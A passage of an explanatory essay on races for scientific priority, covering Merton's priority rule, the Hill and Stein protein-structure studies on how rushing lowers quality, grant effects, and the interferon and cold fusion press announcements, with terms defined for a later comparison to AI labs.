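# Races to announce first in science and among AI labs

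## Why does being first matter in science, and how does it bring in money?

In science, priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery public. Scientists give most or all of the credit for a discovery to whoever published it first, a custom that sociologists and philosophers call the priority rule. Disputes over priority go back centuries, including one between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz over who had invented calculus. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now also race to announce results first, but they make their money by selling products, and it is unclear how much of the explanation for why being first matters in science applies to them.

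A case from biology shows what is at stake for scientists. In 2013 a team at the University of California, Irvine, and a team at Leiden University in the Netherlands each worked out the shape of the same protein complex, an enzyme joined to its partner protein. Leiden had collected its data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for such work, on March 27, 2013, a week before Leiden. The archive hides deposits until publication, so Leiden probably didn't know how close its rival was. The archive released Irvine's structure on June 19 and Leiden's on August 21.

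Irvine's paper came out in *Science* and Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The journals' impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, were 31.5 and 4.0 respectively. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper drew 52 citations and Leiden's drew 39. The economists Hill and Stein (2025) use this pair as their worked example in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. One pair isn't enough to tell how much of the gap came from the order of finishing, but across 1,611 such races, they estimate that losing reduced a paper's citations by 21 percent on average.

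Scientists would say that Irvine scooped Leiden, meaning that it published first while Leiden was working on the same problem. Leiden's authors found out while their manuscript was in peer review, in which other specialists check a paper for a journal and recommend whether to publish it. In structural biology, two to six months usually pass between deposit and release. Scientists who don't want to wait can post a preprint, a manuscript made public before peer review. This lets them claim a result early but also reveals it to competitors, and 80 percent of the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulated findings that way. Under an embargo, a journal gives reporters a paper in advance on condition that they publish nothing about it before a set time.

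### Merton's explanation

In 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton examined disputes over who had made a scientific discovery first. He was puzzled that otherwise dignified and reserved people repeatedly fought fiercely for priority when two of them had made the same discovery independently. Merton noticed that scientists with no claim to the discovery often protested too when they thought the wrong person had received the credit, which vanity does not explain.

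Merton concluded that fights over priority came from a norm. Scientists who publish a finding give it away, because anyone can then use it for free. The only property right they keep is recognition for having produced it. As he put it, "property rights in science become whittled down to just this one." Scientists who insist on priority are therefore defending the only property their job provides, and colleagues who join in are defending a rule they all depend on.

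Recognition for a discovery takes several forms. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) lists some of Merton's examples: a law or effect named after the discoverer, a Nobel Prize, election to a body such as the Royal Society, and a place in the history books. Writers after Merton have added more modest ones, such as a large office and the attention of graduate students.

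Recognition matters more in basic research than elsewhere because there is so little to sell. Irvine and Leiden could not have patented the shape of a natural protein. Rewarding scientists with recognition also benefits everyone else, because they have to disclose a result to get credit for it. Hill and Stein offer a practical reason why the runner-up gets so much less credit, taken from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, who compared open science with commercial technology. They argue that once one team has published, a rival cannot prove that it would have reached the answer unaided. Leiden's sealed and dated deposit is unusual because it comes close to providing that proof.

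### Does the rule put researchers in the right places?

Merton's account explains why scientists fight over priority, but not whether the rest of society should want them to. The priority rule doesn't reward effort or talent, and it gives little or nothing to a team that finishes a week late, which looks harsh and wasteful. The philosopher Michael Strevens nevertheless defended it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treated any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programs, and argued that this one works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. In that case, society should care about the chance that at least one project succeeds, which depends on how researchers divide themselves among the projects.

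Rubin and Schneider give a numerical example based on Strevens's setup. One hundred scientists can each join either a strong project or a weak one. The strong project succeeds with probability *n*/(*n* + 10) if *n* people join it, and the weak one succeeds with probability *m*/(*m* + 50) if *m* people join it. Each extra person raises a project's chance of success, but by less than the person before.

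If all 100 join the strong project, the chance of a discovery is 100/110, or 90.9 percent. The best split puts 70 on the strong project and 30 on the weak one. Their separate chances of success are then 87.5 and 37.5 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.125 × 0.625), or 92.2 percent.

Nobody has to order those 30 people to move. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that whichever project succeeds first takes all the credit, that its members share the credit equally, and that when both succeed either is equally likely to have been first. With everyone on the strong project, each person can expect about 0.91 percent of the credit. The first person to leave for the weak project can expect about 1.07 percent, because the odds there are poor but there is nobody to share with. Others will follow until the two projects look equally attractive:

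| People on strong project | People on weak project | Chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90.9% |
| 90 (where credit seekers stop) | 10 | 91.7% |
| 70 (best for science) | 30 | 92.2% |

So people who care only about their own credit move toward the split that is best for society, though on these assumptions they stop well short of it. The probabilities are invented and the gains are tiny, so the example is useful for the direction of the shift rather than its size. Strevens claimed only that what the rule encourages roughly matches the ideal.

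In Strevens's model, the scientific community as a whole rewards whoever was first, more or less automatically. The main objection, from Rubin and Schneider, is that the community doesn't act as a single body. Individual scientists hear about a discovery from someone they know, attach a name to it and pass the name along, and prestige goes to the person most of them name. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighborhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had published a more general model in the previous issue of the same journal, having begun the work in a dissertation some twenty years earlier. But Schelling went on to write a book for a broad audience, readers tried the model out on their own tables, and it became known as the Schelling model.

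To see how this affects the division of labor, Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists in which newcomers tend to link to people who already have many links. When two scientists made the same discovery at once, every other scientist credited the one whose news reached them by the shortest route, and a discoverer won the prestige if two-thirds of the network credited them. Older and better-connected scientists won more often. When one social group had entered the field earlier than another, its members won 42.3 percent of the contests between the groups and lost 16.7 percent, with the rest tied, although the simulation gave neither group an advantage in skill.

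Rubin and Schneider then let the simulated scientists choose between the strong and the weak project, based partly on how often people of their own group had recently received credit in each. The community started at the ideal 70–30 split and quickly drifted away from it. The network and the two-thirds threshold are modeling choices, so the simulation can't show how far any real field has drifted. Still, the result undercuts the idea that the priority rule is enough to produce an efficient split, because scientists must also expect credit to go to whoever earned it.

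A second success can be valuable in a field where published findings often turn out to be wrong. A second team that independently gets the same answer gives everyone more reason to trust it, but earns very little under the priority rule. A second success does seem to add little when the first was a correct proof.

### From credit to grants

Recognition helps scientists get the money to run a laboratory. Stein (2021), in *Essays on the Economics of Science and Innovation*, calls credit "the primary currency of scientific careers," because it builds the reputations that bring grants, promotions and prizes. For example, a team publishes first, gets into a better journal and collects more citations. A grant panel sees that record and funds the next proposal. The grant pays for staff and equipment, which make the team more likely to be first again. Merton called this compounding advantage the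 Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more.

The effect of winning a grant is hard to measure because scientists who win grants may simply be better and would have done well anyway. In 2018, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt addressed this problem by comparing applicants for Dutch early-career grants who fell just above the funding line with those who fell just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, so if one group later did better, the grant itself is the likely cause.

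The applicants just above the line went on to accumulate more than twice as much funding as those just below. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, an article that discusses the result, gives two reasons for such a gap. Winners had more resources to put into further applications, and losers stopped applying. Some of the difference therefore came from who kept applying rather than from panels favoring previous winners.

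British evidence also suggests that winning early funding brings in more money later, but it raises doubt about what that money achieves. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 finalists for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, half of whom won. They weighted the applicants so that winners and losers matched on age, institution, publications, earlier income and other recorded traits, rather than using the funding line. This method is weaker because the groups may still differ in unrecorded ways. Winners brought in substantially more research income afterward. Overall, they did not publish more papers or draw more citations than the losers, although women who won drew more citations than women who lost. The same article cites an American study in which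 a National Institutes of Health grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years.

Together, these studies provide good evidence that grants lead to more grants, but weaker evidence that they lead to more science and so to more credit.

One line of research suggests that losing can help. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied scientists who had narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health. According to Stein's summary, it found that the near miss led them to more impactful and creative work. Failure might teach lessons or spur people to greater effort. It might also drive out the less determined, so that those who remain look stronger as a group. This is consistent with the Dutch result, which concerns money. A rejected scientist may lose years of funding and still, if they stay in science,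 go on to write better papers.

These studies do not show how much Irvine's nine weeks were worth in money, because they start with a grant decision and do not trace whether winning a race helped to secure the grant. They do show that a small advantage when a grant is decided can be worth a great deal later, and applicants hope that a publication in *Science* will give them such an advantage. Scarce funding presumably makes this worse. An article in *Scientific American*, written soon after success rates at the National Institutes of Health hit an all-time low, argued that competition for shrinking funds may have begun to make the priority rule do more harm than good.

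### Discovery, publication and attention

A researcher can be first to discover something, first to publish it, or first to get the public's attention for it, and these can be different people. In 1935 the philosopher Grete Hermann found a flaw in a celebrated proof by John von Neumann that appeared to rule out any deterministic theory underneath quantum mechanics. Her criticism had no impact at the time. The physicist John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when the field was ready to listen, and he got the prestige. Rubin and Schneider present this as a case of credit going to the person whose name people know.

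In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, the biologists Vale and Hyman (2016) say that priority depends on disclosure, which happens on a definite date, and on validation by other scientists, which can take any length of time and often takes longest for the most novel discoveries. A press conference seldom provides any part of what they consider proper disclosure, which includes all of the data with a written interpretation, a description of the methods full enough for others to replicate and extend the work, and a stable and widely recognized venue.

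A publicity race is a competition to announce a result to the public first, whether or not the supporting work is ready. If scientists applied the priority rule strictly, winning this race would earn no scientific credit, because credit would depend on the date of disclosure. But Rubin and Schneider argue that people credit whoever they hear about first. If so, a scientist who wins the publicity can also get priority and a better chance at grants. Going to the press early can therefore make sense even for a scientist who doesn't care about fame outside the field.

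AI companies also run publicity races, and following them requires a few terms. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. An internal model is one that a lab uses but has not released, so the lab may announce results from a model that outsiders cannot try. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. In a system card, a lab reports a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. Lean, which matters most for the mathematical races, is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

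## Does racing to be first make results worse?

A scientist who thinks a rival may publish first has a reason to publish before the work is as good as they could make it. Charles Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work." The effect of racing on quality is difficult to test because in most fields nobody can score how well scientists carried out a project separately from how interesting its subject is.

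Structural biology is an exception. The Protein Data Bank, where Irvine and Leiden deposited their structures, publishes measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used those measures to test a model predicting that scientists will rush the most important projects the most.

### How the model works

Two scientists have the same idea at around the same time, and neither can see what the other is doing. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. In structural biology, this mostly means trying to grow a crystal of the protein, which takes a lot of trial and error. Investing more raises the chance of success, *g*, with diminishing returns.

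A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to let the project mature before publishing. Quality (*Q*) rises with maturation time (*m*), quickly at first and then more slowly. The finished project is worth its potential (how much credit a perfect answer would bring) multiplied by its quality. Whoever publishes first receives a fraction *W* of that value, and the runner-up receives a smaller fraction *L*, which need not be zero. Both scientists value credit less the later it arrives, with a discount rate of *r*.

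A scientist with no rival should keep working as long as quality is growing, in percentage terms, faster than *r*. A possible rival adds a second cost of waiting, because every extra week gives the other team another week in which to publish first. In the appendix to their paper, Hill and Stein show that if both scientists respond to each other as well as they can, they stop when

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *g*(*W* − *L*) / [Δ(2*W* − *g*(*W* − *L*))]

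The left side is the percentage rate at which quality is improving. This rate falls as the project matures, so a larger right side makes both scientists stop earlier. Δ is the largest possible gap between their starting dates. The added term grows if a rival is more likely to be in the race, if the winner gets much more than the loser, or if the two probably started close together. If both would get equal credit, the term is zero and they take as long as a scientist working alone.

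A project's potential doesn't appear in this equation because doubling it doubles both the gain from waiting and the gain from hurrying. So potential alone is no reason to rush, but it does increase competition. Both scientists invest more at the start in a project that promises more credit, which makes each more likely to get it going. Each then has more reason to fear that the other will publish first, so both publish sooner. The model therefore predicts that the most promising projects will have the most competitors, take the least time and be the worst executed.

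Society would prefer racing scientists to wait. Hill and Stein calculate that a planner who cared about the knowledge, but not about who produced it, would let the project mature for exactly as long as a scientist with no rival would.

### A worked example

A simplified version of Hill and Stein's model, with invented numbers, illustrates how large the effects could be. Suppose quality after *m* years of work is 1 − e^(−*m*), so a project reaches 63 percent of its potential after one year and 86 percent after two. The discount rate is 0.1. A rival publishes at a constant rate *h*, so the chance that the rival has not published after *m* years is e^(−*hm*). Unlike the scientists in the full model, this rival doesn't react to what the first scientist does.

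If the winner takes everything, the scientist's expected reward is

e^(−*rm*) × e^(−*hm*) × (1 − e^(−*m*))

This is largest when e^(−*m*)/(1 − e^(−*m*)) equals *r* + *h*, which gives a quality of 1/(1 + *r* + *h*). With no rival, *h* is zero and quality is 1/1.1, or 0.91. If the rival takes two years on average, *h* is 0.5 and quality is 1/1.6, or 0.625.

Now suppose the winner gets 55 percent of the credit and the loser gets 45 percent. The scientist gets at least 45 percent either way, so only the other 10 points depend on being first. The expected reward becomes e^(−*rm*) × (1 − e^(−*m*)) × (0.45 + 0.10e^(−*hm*)). Maximizing this numerically gives a best quality of about 0.88.

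| Situation | Time before publishing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.4 years | 0.91 |
| Rival, winner takes everything | 1.0 year | 0.625 |
| Rival, loser gets 45% of the credit | 2.1 years | 0.88 |

In the winner-take-all race, waiting the full 2.4 years would cut the chance of being first from 61 to 30 percent, which is too much to give up for a better paper. When the loser gets nearly as much as the winner, the same rival makes little difference. The harm from racing therefore depends heavily on what losers get, or at least on what scientists think they get.

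### Evidence from protein structures

To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to measure four things for each protein. They used only the first structure deposited for each protein, and only projects with a single structure, which left 20,434 structures.

They measured a protein's potential by predicting how highly cited a paper on it would be, using facts scientists knew in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, so it is a rough guide. They measured competition by whether a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public. They measured speed as the time between exposing the crystal to X-rays and depositing the finished structure.

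The quality measure combined three scores. Resolution is the finest detail that the X-ray data can distinguish. R-free measures how badly the proposed structure fits the roughly one-tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third score is the percentage of the protein's building blocks with implausible bond angles, which usually indicate a mistake. The archive calculates or checks all three, so a team can't improve its scores by misreporting them.

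Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, leaving out a group of depositors they later used for comparison. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, on a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, or 11 percent faster. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which on a bell curve would move a structure from the middle to roughly the bottom quarter. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that the results of such projects are "a little sketchier than we might want."

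All of this fits the model, but it would also be expected if important proteins were harder to solve. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which predicts difficulty well. The adjustment explained a lot of the variation in quality but shrank the effect of potential by only about a tenth. They also compared projects from the same laboratory, in case careless scientists are drawn to glamorous proteins. The drop in quality remained, though the difference in speed became too small to distinguish from chance.

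Their best check uses the depositors they had left out, structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to determine the full range of protein shapes, including obscure ones. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less to lose if another team finishes first. If important proteins were harder, these groups should have trouble with them too. The quality of their structures did fall as a protein's potential rose, but much less steeply than other teams' did. On the least promising proteins, the two kinds of team did about equally well. Subtracting one slope from the other leaves a drop of 0.4 standard deviations that Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They think this is probably too low, because structural genomics groups may also care somewhat about priority.

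The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on haste. The structural genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner than the others, on average, without doing worse work. Hill and Stein attribute the speed largely to these groups seldom writing a paper first. That is plausible, but it means that the time to deposit is a poor measure of how much care a team took. It also leaves out the months spent growing crystals, when much of the quality is decided.

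Another weakness is that structures recorded as being in a race scored no worse than others once Hill and Stein had adjusted for size and year. They argue that recorded races are a noisy measure of the competition scientists fear, since many teams hurry to beat a rival who never appears. They therefore compared human proteins with similar proteins from other species, because human proteins attract more competition, presumably for their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures scored 0.2 standard deviations lower on quality. This is evidence about competition only if the quality of human protein structures doesn't differ for some other reason. Hill and Stein checked that human proteins were no more complex, but they couldn't rule out every other explanation.

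Hill and Stein avoided some of these difficulties with a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly assigned what each read about the competition. Those who read that another team was very probably working on it said they would take 11 months to finish, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were probably alone. The first group also planned fewer checks before submitting, but the drop was only 3.4 percent overall, and 5 to 10 percent for repeating the key experiments or running additional ones. People may not do what they say, and they may be reluctant to admit to cutting corners. Even so, the large effect on time and small effect on checks suggest that scientists believe they can hurry without losing much quality.

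### What it costs to repair the damage

Whether a drop of this size matters depends on how the structure is used. A blurry structure may be enough for a general idea of how a protein works, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires a resolution of about 2.5 angstroms or better (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter) and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss the resolution cutoff, and 45 percent miss the R-free cutoff. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure falls short.

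Other scientists eventually fix most of the problem. When Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best version anyone later deposited, about three-quarters of the lost quality came back. But the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average, and it is expensive because the new team usually has to grow a new crystal and start again.

Hill and Stein assumed that a careful second version of a structure costs about as much as a careful first version would have, so they counted the money spent on the rushed version as wasted. A report on the value of the archive implies a cost of about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repairs, depending on how strictly they defined one. The estimated waste is therefore $2.3 to 6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, or $1.5 to 8.8 billion if the cost per structure could be anywhere from $80,000 to $160,000.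 For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The upper end of the range looks too high as an estimate of what racing costs. It includes every repeated structure, even those that were no better than the original, and scientists also return to a protein for other reasons, such as to see it attached to a different molecule. Even the strictest count must include some structures that improved because techniques did. A second team can also sometimes use the first structure as a starting point, which makes the improved version cheaper to produce. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the years that drug developers spent waiting. Hill and Stein offer it only as an order of magnitude, and a figure in the low billions seems reasonable.

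### How much do losers really lose?

In the worked example, racing does little harm if the loser keeps 45 percent of the credit. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein studied the losers of real races and found that they keep a share very close to that.

Races are hard to study because losers often give up, leaving no published paper to count. The Protein Data Bank solves this because a team deposits its structure at about the time it submits its paper, and the archive releases the structure within a year even if the paper never appears. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two or more teams had deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of the structures became public. They excluded races in which the teams finished less than two weeks apart. The races they found involved about 5 percent of all projects between 1999 and 2017.

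Winners were not a perfectly random selection. For example, 28 percent came from one of the world's top 50 universities, compared with 22 percent of losers. But adjusting for the teams' locations, experience and earlier publications barely changed the results. The winning and losing structures were almost identical in quality, as the model would predict, since both teams face the same pressure and rush by the same amount.

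The races were far from winner-take-all. Winning teams published 88 percent of the time, and losing made a team 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish. Losers were about 20 percent less likely to get into one of the ten leading journals. They also received 21 percent fewer citations than winners, which gave them 44 percent of the two teams' combined citations.

Most of the citation penalty came from where the losing papers were published. When Hill and Stein compared winners and losers in the same journal, the gap in citations shrank to 4 percent. Of the losing papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Losing papers published within a month of the winner had no fewer citations, while those published eight months later had about half as many. Part of that difference may arise because teams with weaker papers take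 longer to publish them.

Reputation could outweigh priority. A well-known team that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while an obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. This is good evidence for Rubin and Schneider's argument that credit goes to scientists who are already well known.

Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams also received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work. The drop was 34 percent for people early in their careers and 16 percent for veterans. Newcomers who lost were also 12 percent less likely to publish in the life sciences again during that time. Young researchers therefore have more reason to worry about losing than the 44 percent figure alone would give them.

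But most scientists worry about a rival publishing first far more than the data justify. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then to imagine that a rival had published the same result in *Science*.

| | Scientists' estimate | All projects in the archive | Projects most like the one in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
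| Chance that a losing project gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9 percent of those contacted replied, and they may have been more anxious than the rest. The archive also includes only rivals who solved nearly the same protein, while a scientist might feel beaten by a paper that overlaps in some other way. That could explain part of the difference in the first row, but it is harder to see how it would explain the other two.

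These mistaken beliefs help explain how a fairly mild penalty could noticeably lower quality, since scientists decide when to publish based on what they expect to happen. A loss of 59 percent leaves the loser with about 29 percent of the combined credit. Using that figure in the worked example, with the same rival, lowers the best quality from 0.88 to about 0.77. Exaggerating the chance that a rival exists would lower it further. If this is right, telling scientists the true odds would do some good even without changing how credit is awarded.

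### When haste produces wrong answers

A rushed protein structure is usually imprecise but broadly correct, while in fields that rely on statistics, haste can produce false findings. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan examined this with a computer simulation of a population of competing scientists.

*Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies* (2019), an earlier summary of the model, describes scientists competing to be the first to get a statistically significant result about a phenomenon. A larger sample gives them a better chance of detecting a real effect, but it takes longer to collect, and someone else may publish first. Ways of working that earn more credit become more common over time, as successful traits do in biological evolution, so the simulated scientists, unlike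 Hill and Stein's, don't have to calculate the best sample size.

Tiokhin and colleagues found that when the simulation rewarded priority, the population drifted toward small samples, which made research less reliable and the average study less informative. A made-up example shows why. Suppose scientists test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true, and use the usual standard, under which 5 percent of false ideas pass by luck. Four false ideas will pass. If samples are large enough to detect 80 percent of real effects, 16 true ideas also pass, and one in five published findings is wrong. If samples detect only 30 percent, six true ideas pass, and two in five findings are wrong, even though nobody cheated.

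In the simulation, the damage fell when each study took more work to set up, presumably because there was then less to gain from running a quick one. It also fell when coming second earned a larger reward, which some journals have begun to offer. This second result agrees with Hill and Stein's equation, in which the pressure to rush disappears as the loser's share approaches the winner's.

A simulation can show that competition for priority is enough to produce unreliable research, but not how much of the unreliable research in a real field comes from it. Scientists also use small samples because large ones cost money. The simulation does show that standards could slip across a field even if no individual decided to lower them, because those who kept taking larger samples would be first less often and fewer people would copy them.

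### Is it worth it to have results sooner?

A rough answer today can be worth more than a good answer next year, and without competition people may not work hard on a problem at all. Hill and Stein accept both points. Their model already accounts for the first, because its planner discounts the future and would still like scientists to slow down. In the model, racing pushes scientists to publish earlier than the value of having the result sooner justifies.

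That conclusion assumes that society is exactly as impatient as the scientist, which is sometimes false. In the worked example, a planner with a discount rate of 0.6 instead of 0.1 would choose a quality of 0.625, the same as a scientist in a winner-take-all race. A rate that high might be reasonable during an epidemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team quickly solved and released the structure of the virus's spike protein, and vaccine developers relied on it. But AstraZeneca accidentally gave half doses to some volunteers in its vaccine trial, a mistake that Hill and Stein think probably came from extreme time pressure. Scientists said the mistake weakened their confidence in the results.

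The harm from racing depends largely on whether others can build on unfinished work. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of more than 5,000 egg proteins from over 700 species of bird. If he had published a year earlier with half the species, someone else could have added the rest, and no work would have been wasted. But improving a protein structure can mean starting over. Hill and Stein imagine a scientist who could reach a resolution of 2.5 angstroms in a year but stops after six months at a coarser 3.0. Anyone who wants the better structure must then spend a full year on it, so the field spends 18 months on 12 months of work.

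For protein structures, the time saved by racing doesn't seem worth the loss in quality. The most promising structures came out about two and a half months sooner than the least promising, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Biologists who needed only the rough shape got it slightly sooner, but anyone who needed a precise structure probably waited much longer than if the first team had taken its time.

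Hill and Stein's figures begin when a team already has a crystal in the X-ray beam, so they don't show whether the prospect of winning led more teams to try to grow one, or to try harder. In the model, having two teams try to grow a crystal is useful because it raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Once one team has a crystal, a second only adds pressure. Early structural biologists had a custom that suited both stages. A team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others usually left them alone to finish. The custom died out as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Hill and Stein don't claim to know how much competition would be best for science, and their data can't show it.

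### Do the findings apply to other fields?

Hill and Stein give three conditions for the same pattern to appear elsewhere. Scientists must agree in advance on which projects are promising, or they won't crowd into the same ones. They must be much worse off coming second than first. Quality must also come from steady work, so that spending less time makes the result worse. Racing might not lower quality in a field where quality depends on sudden insights.

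They also repeated their survey experiment in other fields, including cell biology, ecology, immunology, optics, condensed matter physics and social psychology. They contacted nearly 100,000 researchers, and 8,237 replied. In every field, people who imagined a likely rival said they would finish sooner. In all but one, they said they would do fewer checks, although the effect was not always distinguishable from chance. Structural biologists were unusual in how strongly they expected important projects to attract rivals, so the tendency for the best projects to be the worst executed is probably weaker in other fields. The response rate of 8 percent is low, and the questions were about imaginary projects. The answers make it likely that scientists in many fields hurry when they expect competition, but the survey did not measure how much worse the published work is as a result.

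The survey did not include mathematics. Mathematicians have widely known lists of important unsolved problems, so the first condition holds. The second may hold more strongly than in biology. Hill and Stein suggest that a losing paper in an experimental field can still attract attention as a replication, which counts for less in pure mathematics. The third condition is doubtful. A few more months of work on a protein crystal usually sharpens the picture somewhat, but checking a proof for that long may change nothing, or may reveal an error that invalidates it.

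## What happened when scientists went to the press first?

A biologist who rushes to solve a protein structure still deposits it in a public archive, where anyone can see how good it is. But scientists sometimes tell reporters about a result before other specialists can check it. In four well-known cases between 1980 and 2014, the scientists who did this had a close rival. The cases differ in how much money depended on the announcement, how much evidence existed that day and whether the claim was true.

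### Interferon, 1980

Interferon is a protein that human cells release when a virus infects them. By the late 1970s some doctors hoped it could treat cancer, but they had hardly any to test. The Finnish virologist Kari Cantell made a crude extract from the pooled white blood cells of 90,000 donors. Anyone who got bacteria to make the human protein could produce it in bulk.

Biogen, a biotechnology company that couldn't afford its own laboratory, paid the molecular biologist Charles Weissmann to try to get bacteria to make interferon at the University of Zurich. In *The end of the road*, Weissmann (2012) recalls that Biogen was technically bankrupt until the drug company Schering-Plough paid $8 million for 16 percent of it and acquired the rights to three projects, including interferon. On Christmas Day 1979, his group found bacteria making active interferon. They applied for a patent on January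 8, 1980, and Biogen held a press conference on January 16, before a paper appeared in *Nature*.

Biogen had a good reason to file for a patent before saying anything. Britain's Medical Research Council had tried to patent interferon in 1958, soon after two researchers at its institute discovered it. *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'* (Timmermann, 2019) reports that the council could not get a British patent because more than six months had passed since the first publication. But once Biogen had filed, it could have waited for publication in *Nature*.

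The substance made by Biogen's bacteria fought viruses, and immunological tests identified it as human interferon, but the bacteria made almost none of it. That autumn, *Recombinant DNA* (Yih, 1980), a magazine article critical of the new industry, reported that the rival company Genentech was getting up to 100,000 molecules from each bacterial cell, more than 50,000 times Biogen's yield. Those figures imply that Biogen's cells were making fewer than two molecules each.

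Genentech was working with the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, whose institute had purified human interferon in 1978. According to Weissmann, the two companies cloned the gene a few months after he did, possibly with help from his widely circulated preprint.

Schering-Plough's shares rose by about $3.60 the day after the news appeared, according to Yih. Time's *The Big IF in Cancer* put the rise at almost $8, or about 25 percent. An investment firm that Yih quotes thought Schering needed good news because it was about to lose the patent on an antibiotic that brought in at least 40 percent of its worldwide earnings. The firm added that competitors with brighter prospects had no incentive to announce early successes. That was a guess, and if Weissmann's dates are right, Genentech had no such success to withhold in January.

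Spyros Andreopoulos, who ran the news office at Stanford University's medical center, criticized the episode that year in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, "Gene Cloning by Press Conference." He objected to announcing research through reporters before other scientists could read and judge it, even if the result was correct. Weissmann remembers a different complaint from colleagues, that he was working for a company while holding a university post. He notes that many of them were doing the same a few years later.

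The claim announced in January 1980, that bacteria could make human interferon, was correct. In October 1980 another paper in *Nature*, *Human leukocyte interferon produced by E. coli is biologically active*, reported that interferon from bacteria had protected squirrel monkeys against a lethal virus. Hopes for a general cancer drug mostly failed once doctors had enough interferon for larger trials. American regulators approved it in 1986 for a rare blood cancer, and it later became a standard treatment for hepatitis C. Worldwide sales were approaching $1 billion a year by 1996, according to MIT News.

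### Cold fusion, 1989

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann said at a University of Utah press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature and that it released more energy than their apparatus used. Physicists had been trying to get useful energy from fusion for nearly four decades, with machines that cost millions of dollars and reached 100 million degrees.

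Their rival was Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, also in Utah. Jones made a much smaller claim, that he had detected neutrons, a sign of fusion, at levels barely above the natural background. He did not report excess heat.

The two universities had tried to avoid a race. According to a chronology from the Brigham Young side, hosted by Montclair State University, they agreed on March 6 to publish simultaneously, before a meeting in May where Jones was due to speak. They also agreed to exchange preprints and to make no further public comment until both had submitted their papers. But according to Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024), Pons and Fleischmann sent their paper early, and to protect their patent claims, Utah's administrators held the press conference before it was published.

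The journalist Gary Taubes put more weight on the rivalry. According to Deseret News' *Book keeps heat on cold fusion debate*, he argued that the two chemists went public before they had solid data because they thought they were competing with Brigham Young University. They believed that Jones had stepped up his research after seeing theirs.

Utah's governor soon asked the state legislature for $5 million. The university's president, Chase Peterson, suggested to members of Congress that $25 million would help set up a research center, and Time's *Fusion Illusion* reported that some members seemed eager to provide it. Pons, Fleischmann, Peterson and Jones testified at a House hearing on April 26, less than five weeks after the press conference.

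By then many other laboratories were trying to repeat the experiment. Physics Today reported that groups in several countries had detected neutrons or other particles, usually in sporadic bursts. But attempts at Los Alamos, MIT, Yale, Caltech and hundreds of other places failed. At MIT nearly 40 people worked on it and began each day by "reviewing the rumors." *Quest for Fusion* (1989), in Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science, reported that the university's effort took over a nuclear astrophysics laboratory for months. The hasty claim therefore mostly took up the time of people who had no part in making it.

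In May, physicists at a meeting of the American Physical Society gave the work a vote of no confidence. By August, most physicists had decided that the effect didn't exist, but the university still spent $4.5 million that month on a cold fusion institute, which closed in 1991. The publicity had brought in attention and some money before anyone could say whether the effect was real.

### The human genome, 2000

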